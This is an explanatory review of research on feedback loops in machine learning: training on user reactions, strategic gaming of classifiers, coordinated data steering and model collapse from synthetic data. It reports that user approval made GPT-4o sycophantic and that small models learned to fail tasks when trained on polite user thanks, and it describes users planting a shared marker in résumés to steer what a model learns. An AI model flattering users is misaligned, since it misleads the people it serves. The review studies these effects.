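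Users' preference for replies that encourage them to hand over their judgement does not necessarily carry over into the model. In a further test, *Who's in Charge?* used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This neither raised nor lowered the share of replies that encouraged users to hand over their judgement. The prompts were artificial, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's view that other reward signals can limit the effect of users' ratings.

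Users' reactions can also influence a system through the company's decisions. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's announcement that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026 drew new protests, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day (Fortune, 2026).

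### Thanks for a failure

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem within days. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when nobody intervenes. The experiments used small language models and simulated users in 127 runs, or "lives", of up to a year. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those at night.

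Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Scores range from 0 to 100, and the model started at about 13. The first experiment compared five arrangements.

| Who chose the lessons | Evidence used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| An "oracle" | The true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
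| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | None | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. In the year-long runs, those that also received the user's reactions ended at an average of 5, while the single run with true outcomes ended at 61. The fixed rule accepted no failures, but it yielded at most seven lessons in two weeks, and its runs ended between 14 and 61.

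Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from the user's request and reaction, without seeing the result. The judge stayed fixed during a run, so the learner could not influence it. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. The second faced more realistic users, who sometimes gave up politely. In one case, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score. In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. These models had learned not to complete a purchase, when completing one is most of what a model learns in WebShop.

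A third version of the judge first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63, but a single polite give-up on the first night ruined the fifth run. The four good runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the oracle. Having too few lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier runs had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the oracle to two lessons a day.

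Across 97 of the two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score). This figure is partly circular because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since all the models start at about the same level. In seven of 20 runs with the separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and in the remaining run the model never learned from anything.

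The last experiment used τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Customers see the conversation but not the database, so they could not see whether the assistant had succeeded. For example, a cancellation that never went through can look complete. The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures.

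How much a thank-you reveals depends on how often it follows success and failure:

share of thanked attempts that succeeded = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the share of all attempts that succeed, a is the chance of thanks after a success, and b is the chance after a failure. Before any training, the judge found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures in retail, but after 6% of successes and 30% of failures for the airline. If 20% of attempts succeed, 68% of the approved attempts in retail are successes, compared with 5% for the airline. Approval from an airline customer was therefore a sign of failure, perhaps because the correct response to some requests was to refuse them.

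After 30 days of learning from users' reactions, the larger of two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. When the same model learned from true outcomes instead, it fell to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks, and it improved on those, from 28% to 35%, but got worse at the rest. Kongsilp suggests that such lopsided lessons may narrow a model's skills, but did not test this. There were only three runs of each kind, so the overall difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. But the difference was larger on airline tasks, where the model completed 2% after learning from reactions and 35% after learning from true outcomes.

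All these users were simulated, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. A larger model might judge its own work better, but it could not learn anything from a user's reaction that the user didn't know.

### What users know that models miss

Users often know something the model does not. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on users' comments from real conversations, which are noisy, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that these mixed results are largely due to how researchers measure the benefit.

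The researchers planted errors in 2,000 answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and also took 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. Two models revised each answer, once with the user's comment and once without. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the comment fixed the problem and the one made without it did not.

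| Reviser and type of problem | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors fixed, by 3 percentage points for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker one. The judge tended to miss the problems that the revising model could not fix alone, and it favoured stylistic changes over corrections. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that users' comments were useless when they were in fact supplying what the models lacked.

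Real complaints provide weaker evidence than planted errors. A model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, which favors the revision written with the complaint in view. Its judgments agreed well with a human check for planted errors but poorly for real complaints. The experiment also tested revisions of individual answers, not a retrained model. Even so, the results on planted errors show that a reaction can contain information that another model's opinion can't replace.

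Not all of that information belongs in a model that serves everyone. Only 48% of the real comments applied to other people with the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a preference rather than pointing out an error.

### When reactions are a good guide

Training on users' reactions is most likely to improve an assistant if users can see the outcome, the reward distinguishes satisfaction from success, and the developer keeps tests that don't depend on users' approval. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured the gap between satisfaction and success at Amazon. Three people rated 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers without knowing the results. The agents had failed to do what the customer wanted in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and 57.3% of the whole sample,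 so a good rating did not help predict success.

A model that could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better. In a larger set of conversations, 40% had failed, but only 20% of those the model approved had failed. The human raters read transcripts, so they never waited for a refund that didn't arrive. A real customer eventually finds out that the refund isn't coming, which is a reason to collect reactions later. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, since actions are less affected by politeness.

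Developers need to measure user satisfaction as well as task success, because an assistant can carry out an instruction and still disappoint the person who gave it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that some fully completed tasks left those users dissatisfied. Developers should keep the two measures separate so that a rise in one can't hide a fall in the other. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about how much time they spent. It still tracks how often they return, a measure on which the sycophantic update had done well.

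After that update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. Cursor monitors how often Composer edits code, which is another check that doesn't rely on users' approval. These checks must be precise when updates are frequent, because each new version differs little from the last. Bodhwani and colleagues' better-informed judge ranked 25 agents almost correctly overall, but it picked the worse agent in 31% of pairs with similar success rates.

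## What happens when users try to steer the system?

Some people change their behaviour to influence a model, unlike a customer who thanks a chatbot out of politeness after a failed purchase. Borrowers rearrange their accounts before applying for a loan, and listeners skip a song they enjoy so that a music service won't recommend many similar ones. The data may then no longer mean what they did when the developer trained the model.

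### A game in which the lender moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes users' attempts to steer a system as a game with two moves. First, the developer publishes a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories such as "accept" and "reject". Each person then sees the rule and may alter their data, which takes effort or money. They want to be accepted, but not if the change takes more than acceptance is worth to them. The developer wants decisions that fit people's original data, so it does best with a rule that accounts for how people will react.

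Suppose a lender grants loans to anyone with a credit score of at least 600. There are 300 applicants, two at each score from 550 to 699. Those who start at 600 or above would repay, and the rest would not. Applicants can raise their scores by opening accounts and moving balances around, which costs $2 a point and doesn't affect whether they repay. A loan is worth $101 to each of them, so nobody buys more than 50 points.

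| Lender's bar | Who buys points | Bad risks accepted | Correct decisions | Average cost to good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Nobody (the rule is new) | 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 600 | Applicants from 550 to 599 | 100 | 67% | $0 |
| 625 | Applicants from 575 to 624 | 50 | 83% | $6.50 |
| 650 | Applicants from 600 to 649 | 0 | 100% | $25.50 |

With the cutoff at 650, a bad risk who starts at 599 can reach only 649, so the lender's decisions are all correct again. But good risks who start between 600 and 649 now have to spend up to $100 each to get loans they used to qualify for with their original scores.

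*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Retraining may not find the best cutoff. A lender that started with a cutoff of 600 and kept retraining on the latest scores would raise it one point at a time and stop at 625, which is performatively stable. At that point, slightly more than half of the applicants exactly at the cutoff are good risks, so rejecting them would increase the number of mistakes.

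To go straight to 650, the lender has to know how hard it is for applicants to gain a point. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when each set of data has its own price, as when a family that wants to look bookish buys the missing books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of what spammers lose by changing a message. For example, a spammer who removes the link to a malicious site has little reason to send the message. The approach beat a standard classifier even when the estimates were wrong and there was only a little gaming, though the researchers simulated the spammers' reactions.

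Hardt and colleagues object to the alternative of keeping the rule secret, arguing that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

### The cost to honest applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the last column of the table the social burden of a rule, which is the average cost that people who deserve to be accepted would have to pay to meet it. The paper proves that the social burden rises whenever an institution becomes more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming. The proof assumes that looking like a better risk always has a cost, and that larger changes cost more. An institution can then keep out more gamers only by raising its bar, and the higher bar applies to honest people too.

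The theorem doesn't specify how far to raise the bar. In the example, raising it from 600 to 625 eliminates half of the wrong decisions with about a quarter of the burden of raising it to 650. Milli and colleagues argue that many institutions should stop somewhere in between, especially when people who deserve acceptance would struggle to meet a higher bar. They give the example of an aid agency that uses a model to find disaster victims.

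The burden can also fall unequally. If some applicants have to pay $4 a point because they have less spare money or worse information, their burden is twice everyone else's. The difference is $6.50 when the bar is at 625 and $25.50 when it is at 650. These applicants will buy no more than 25 points, so a bar of 650 causes the lender to wrongly reject the good risks among them who start between 600 and 624.

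Milli and colleagues looked for a similar inequality in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each point was equally hard for everyone to gain, every increase in the score required for a loan widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The researchers had to assume this equal difficulty, and they did not observe anyone trying to raise a score. The data therefore show who would be further from a higher threshold, but not how much lenders' defences against gaming burden people in practice.

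### Gaming and real improvement

In the lending example so far, applicants have raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay, but some changes that raise a score also make the applicant a better candidate. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey by Podimata (2025), separates features that help cause an outcome from those that only tend to accompany it. Studying more and changing schools to get a higher class rank may improve a college application equally, but only studying makes the student a better candidate.

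Suppose applicants in the example raise their scores by paying off debt, and anyone who reaches 600 this way becomes a good risk. If the bar stays at 600, all 300 applicants get loans and repay them. If the lender moves it to 650, the 100 applicants who start below 600 can't reach the new bar, so they don't try. They remain bad risks, and the lender correctly rejects them. The lender's decisions are 100% correct with either bar, but the lower one leads to 100 more good loans. The lender therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether a high bar has prevented gaming or discouraged people from improving.

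A lender could find out by comparing repayment by people who raised their scores with repayment by people who had the same scores all along. To do this, it must have lent to some of the people who raised their scores, and a lender that has already raised its minimum score may not have.

### An experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets small loans, and some borrowers have learned how to influence the result. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The researchers then tested whether a model could anticipate such behaviour. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what a model inferred from their phone use.

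The experiment involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their use, such as the number of calls and texts. It had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment and used their phones as they liked. This showed their natural behaviour.
2. In others, they earned or lost money for a single, randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their responses showed how costly each behaviour was to change.
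3. Finally, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app's model judged that they had some characteristic, such as a high income. Chance decided whether a participant faced a standard model or a "strategy-robust" one, and whether the app disclosed the formula.

The robust model assumes that people respond like this:

behaviour = natural behaviour + (reward per action / cost of changing that behaviour)

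The standard income formula deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer. A typical participant was estimated to send one fewer text a week for each 0.035 cents deducted, so this formula should lead to about 11 fewer. The robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents, which should lead to about three fewer. It kept most of the standard formula's reward for outgoing calls, which are harder to change.

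If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the developer could adjust the formula to compensate. But people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. By the study's estimates, someone at the 90th percentile finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Once people respond, the number of texts they send partly reflects their skill at gaming the formula, and differences in that skill cause errors in the model's income estimates.

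The next table gives the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

| Model | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard formula secret, disclosing it increased the error by 23%, while switching to the robust model and disclosing its formula increased the error by 9.3%. When both formulas were public, the robust model's error was 11% lower than the standard model's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance.

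Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well in this experiment. When participants did not know it, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that would earn them less. But they had only a week for each challenge, while the fraudster had studied his lender for several months.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the usual remedy, retraining on the latest data. After about four rounds, retraining did nearly as well as the robust model, but then it got worse. The model that predicted intelligence eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained.

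The experiment shows that anticipating manipulation can work with real people and real money. It tells us less about how much a lender would gain. The formulas used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read them on a small screen, and phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income. A formula with hundreds of inputs would be harder to understand, so people might game it less, or they might find a weakness the developer had missed. Measuring how hard each behaviour was to change also took weeks of paid trials. When the researchers asked 171 people to guess how participants would respond, the difficulty implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty.

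### Listeners who train their recommender

A borrower wants the lender to think well of them, whether or not that is accurate, while someone who uses a music service usually wants it to learn their tastes. The listener may still misreport those tastes, because a click both chooses what plays now and affects what the service plays later.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people choose their clicks to influence later recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online to use it, and analysed 657 of them after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others believed that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session,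 the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

The player actually chose every song at random from the same collection, so differences in the music could not explain differences between the groups. Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who had heard that listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations also changed almost every behaviour the researchers measured.

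The second result is the better evidence that people plan ahead. Anyone who hears that a button is important may press it more, whether or not they hope to gain from it. The study found no significant difference in this response between people who expected recommendations and those who did not. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may steer out of habit, carried over from services they use every day, and argue that a wish to please the researchers can't be the main explanation.

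In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they steered recommendations in daily life. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many of them. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

The experiment casts doubt on the common assumption that a person's reaction to a song depends only on the song. Suppose a service has always learned from likes and switches to listening time. Its old records show how long people listened when they thought listening time didn't affect their recommendations. Once they find out that it does, they may cut short the songs they are embarrassed to enjoy, and a model that did well on the old records will then make wrong predictions about them. The experiment did not measure whether steering made recommendations better or worse, because it had no working recommender.

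### Rejected applicants and the rising bar

Companies sometimes tell rejected applicants what would have got them accepted. Researchers call the changes people then make "recourse". *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when applicants competing for limited resources follow such advice and the company retrains its model on the result. In the study, recourse tended to push both logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and small neural networks towards ever higher standards. Recourse then became harder, and the advice became less reliable.

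Advice on how to get approved by a system can stop working when many people follow it. Suppose a lender has enough money for 100 loans. From 200 applicants, it accepts the 100 who score at least 650 and tells the others that 650 would have been enough. Fifty of them raise their scores to 650 and reapply alongside 200 new applicants, 100 of whom also meet that standard. The lender still has enough money for only 100 loans, so it has to raise the minimum score. Most of the 50 are rejected again, even though the advice they worked to follow was correct when they received it.

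The higher standard may be justified. If the 50 became better risks, the lender is choosing from a stronger group. If they only learned to look better, everyone has to do more to get one of the same 100 loans. Either way, first-time applicants face a higher standard than earlier applicants did, which Liu and colleagues compare to a barrier to entry in economics. They propose two changes to the method, Fair-top-k and Dynamic Continual Learning, which in their tests significantly reduced how much rejected applicants had to change to be approved. A simpler precaution would be for the lender to promise that its advice will remain valid for a fixed period, though it would then have to fund everyone who followed it.

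### Users who act together

One person's data rarely change what a large model learns, but a group can agree to change theirs in the same way. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). They assume that a fraction of users coordinate, everyone else behaves as usual, and the company trains on data from both groups.

Suppose a website for freelancers trains a model to recognise skills from résumés. A group of members who feel that it overlooks their editing skills all add the same unusual punctuation mark to their résumés and list editing as a skill. If the model learns to connect the mark with editing, it will recommend people who use the mark for editing jobs. What matters is how many of the résumés with the mark come from the group:

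group's share of marked résumés = α / (α + (1 − α)u)

Here α is the group's share of all users, and u is the share of other users who have the mark anyway. If 50 of 100,000 users join the group and 1 in 10,000 of the others already uses the mark, the group supplies 83% of the marked résumés. If the group chose a common phrase that 5% of the others use, it would supply only 1% and would need almost 5,000 members to supply half.

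A tiny group of users can teach a model something about a rare pattern, but it takes a large group to change what the model has learned about a common one. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested their theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés. They found that very small groups could have considerable influence. The researchers edited the data themselves, so the tests did not show whether real users would join such a group and keep to the plan.

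Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments with text classifiers and recommenders, Karan, Vincent and colleagues found that a group that succeeded alone could lose much of its influence when a second group pursued its own aim (*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, 2025). A developer may also defeat a group unintentionally. Cleaning the text before training could remove the punctuation mark, and privacy methods that limit how much a model can learn from any one person also limit what it can learn from a few people.

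Users can also steer a system through ratings. If a developer uses feedback to train a single language model for all its users, feedback from a few of them can change what the model tells everyone else. Users can also change a model without meaning to. Their ordinary approval of its responses probably helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

### When steering improves a model

Whether strategic behaviour makes a model less accurate depends largely on who changes their data. Milli and colleagues describe an employer whose model treats grammatical mistakes in an application as a sign of carelessness. This may be reasonable for native speakers, but a careful non-native speaker can make the same mistakes. Suppose the model rejects all 200 non-native applicants, half of whom are qualified, so 100 of its decisions are correct. Some of them then ask a friend to correct their grammar, and the model accepts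 them. Its accuracy rises only if more than half of those it now accepts are qualified.

| Who gets help | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 of 200 |
| 60 qualified, 20 unqualified | 60 | 80 | 140 of 200 |
| 20 qualified, 60 unqualified | 20 | 40 | 60 of 200 |

The applicants do the same thing in both of the last two rows, and none becomes better at the job. The model improves if qualified people are more likely than others to make the effort, and gets worse if they are less likely. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the Kenya paper, makes the same point in general terms. A developer may do better to keep a behaviour in the model if the people it wants to select can change that behaviour more easily than others can.

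Steering a recommender is more likely to help, because the user and the company running it often want the same result. Someone who watches every video about car crashes but regrets it afterwards can scroll past the next one, and the service will learn what they would rather see. This works only if they are right about how the service learns. If it counts pauses as well as clicks, a viewer who pauses at a crash video to decide whether to click may be shown more of them.

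The freelancers who add the punctuation mark also improve the model if they can edit and it had been overlooking them. But their success could soon undo this improvement. Once others notice that the mark brings in editing work, people who can't edit will add it too, and the model will need another way to tell the two groups apart.

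## Does a model get worse when its own output returns as training data?

People also influence future models by publishing text that current models write, such as the shopkeeper's product descriptions. Researchers call this text synthetic data when it is used for training. In model collapse, each model learns mainly from the previous model's output, and the models first lose rare cases and later most of their variety.

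### How copying loses information

Suppose a dialect word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a body of text, and a model learns that frequency exactly. The model writes a sample of 1,000 words, which becomes the only training text for its successor. The dialect word has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of not appearing in the sample. If the word is missing, the successor gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. In other samples the word appears two or three times and becomes more common, so its average frequency over many repetitions stays the same. But if the copying continues for long enough, the word has a 99.9% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of replacing every other word.

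The same thing happens to a bell curve:

1. Draw n values from the curve.
2. Calculate their average and their variance (the average squared distance from that average), and fit a new curve with those two numbers.
3. Discard the old values, draw n values from the new curve, and repeat.

Values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so each new curve tends to be a little too narrow:

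expected variance after t rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, the expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds. If the curve narrows that much and its centre stays the same, a value that used to turn up once in 370 draws turns up about once in 1.4 million. A typical run ends with only about 13% of the original variance. The average is higher because the curve happens to widen in a few runs.

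Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance. This keeps the expected variance constant, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds and eventually approaches zero. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the previous one and nothing corrects the difference.

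In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish this sampling error from errors in fitting. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters puts many values in the empty space between them. The training method may also favour some solutions over others. In either case, the next model learns the mistake as if it were a feature of the real data.

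Many systems have a temperature setting, and a low temperature can speed up the loss by making likely words even more likely. If a model gives one word a 60% chance and the only alternative 40%, a temperature of 0.3 raises the first word's share to 79%. A successor trained on this text will use the word 99% of the time at the same temperature.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. The next model trained on that collection and wrote another one, and so on. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

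The researchers measured performance by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but performance fell only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of it into every round.

The text itself could deteriorate badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Penalising repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity. Later models tended to produce text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some that it would never have generated.

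A perplexity of 28 is a clear loss but far from total failure, since the model had scored 115 before training on any of the articles. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in a 2023 version of the experiment, the error rose, then fell, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The experiment also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, and this probably caused some of the narrowing.

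### Keeping the old data

The experiment's strongest assumption is that each new collection of data replaces the last. Developers have no reason to delete their old data, and old pages stay on the web when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared accumulating data with replacing it.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data in this experiment was therefore machine-generated. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that collection alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from round to round when each new collection replaced the earlier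 data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with a larger synthetic collection each round.

A simple regression model shows why. The table gives its error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Round | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic collection | Keep everything |
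|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each round's output replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of new noise to what is already there. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first round, even at round 100, when only 1% of the data is original.

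Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a test with generated images of faces. The models kept broad differences such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses and other accessories. A low average error can therefore hide the kind of loss that defines early collapse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the start. Hardt analysed what happens when some arrives in every round, as part of his work on stable signals. Here the stable signal is the real distribution of text, meaning how likely each next word is in each context. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, then

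distance from the real distribution after t rounds = λᵗ × starting distance

With 10% real data, λ is 0.9, and the starting model's influence falls to about 12% after 20 rounds. That influence still fades to zero if the share of real data shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. If the share starts at 10% and halves every round, the sum never exceeds 20%, and about 81% of the starting model's errors remain permanently.

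Keeping old data slows this process. Suppose the developer starts with one batch and adds another of the same size each round, again 10% real, without deleting anything. About 77% of the starting model's influence then remains after 20 rounds, because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing pool. Old data is therefore worth keeping if it is good human text, but not if it is full of a bad model's errors.

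Hardt's formula describes a model that learns its training distribution perfectly from unlimited data. Without any real data, such a model would never change, whereas the bell curve would collapse. The formula shows how real data corrects existing errors, but it omits the sampling error that creates new ones.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixing. They studied regression on a single mixture of real and synthetic data, without repeated rounds, and found that when there is plenty of data

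error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is how far the synthetic data departs from the real relationship. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the errors are:

| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
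| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

With 10% synthetic data, collecting 100 times as many examples only halves the error, instead of cutting it by the expected 99%. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem. When real data is plentiful, the best weight for synthetic examples in this model is close to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues' paper is the source of the frequent claim that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and the published version lowered the figure to 0.1%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise says that even a small proportion can be enough. But "collapse" here means that larger datasets stop improving the model. In the table, replacing 1% of the data with quite poor synthetic data makes almost no difference with 10,000 examples, and the error is still tiny with a million.

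Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories. Moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement that came with more data. The researchers expect this improvement to stop eventually, but it had not stopped in their experiment. When the training text was entirely synthetic, larger models did better up to a point, after which smaller ones overtook them.

Much of the dispute comes from how people define "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. The main results are compatible once their assumptions are compared.

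| Work | Training data | Test for collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Latest model's output, with or without 10% of the original data | Rare cases vanish, then variety | Clear loss without original data, minor loss with it |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All data so far, with no new human data | Error keeps growing | Error stays limited, with some loss of detail in images |
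| Hardt | Real and synthetic data in every round, without sampling error | Starting model's errors persist | Errors fade if enough real data keeps arriving |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixture with a fixed synthetic share | More data stops helping | Improvement stops unless the synthetic share approaches zero |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, its error may stay within limits for a hundred rounds and still be higher than it would have been with the same amount of human text. The comparison with human text matters most to a developer deciding whether to pay for human writing.

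### Is one real example enough?

In May 2026, King's College London announced that adding a single data point from outside the loop could prevent model collapse. This means one new point in every round, rather than one in total. The result comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version.

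The next table uses the bell curve to show the effect such a point can have. Each round uses 100 values, some from the original curve and the rest from the latest fitted one. The figures are long-run averages, and the last column is in standard deviations of the original curve.

| Real values in each round | Variance kept | Typical error in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.58 |
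| 10 | 95% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.10 |

Including one real value in each round prevents total collapse, but the curve is still too narrow and often in the wrong place. One real value works about as well in a round of 10,000 values as in a smaller round, because the extra synthetic values dilute it but also reduce the sampling error by the same proportion.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, an assumption about the parameters that the developer builds into the training, can also prevent collapse in some models but not in others. In their example of a model that counts events, a prior that favoured low counts still let the average fall to zero, while outside data prevented this.

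One human sentence per round may not be enough to keep a chatbot from getting worse. A bell curve has only two parameters, and any real value helps estimate both. But a language model has to retain a huge number of separate facts and expressions, and a sentence about church towers won't preserve a dialect word. Moore-Colyer reports in Live Science that the researchers have yet to test the principle on larger and more complex models.

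*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to prevent collapse, and that more human data is needed than earlier research implied. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares ways to use a limited number of training examples in physics and mathematics. Adding a new real question helped more than adding another generated answer to an existing question. Generated questions seemed to help too, but only because they enlarged the training set. When the number of examples was the same, extra answers to the original questions worked better.

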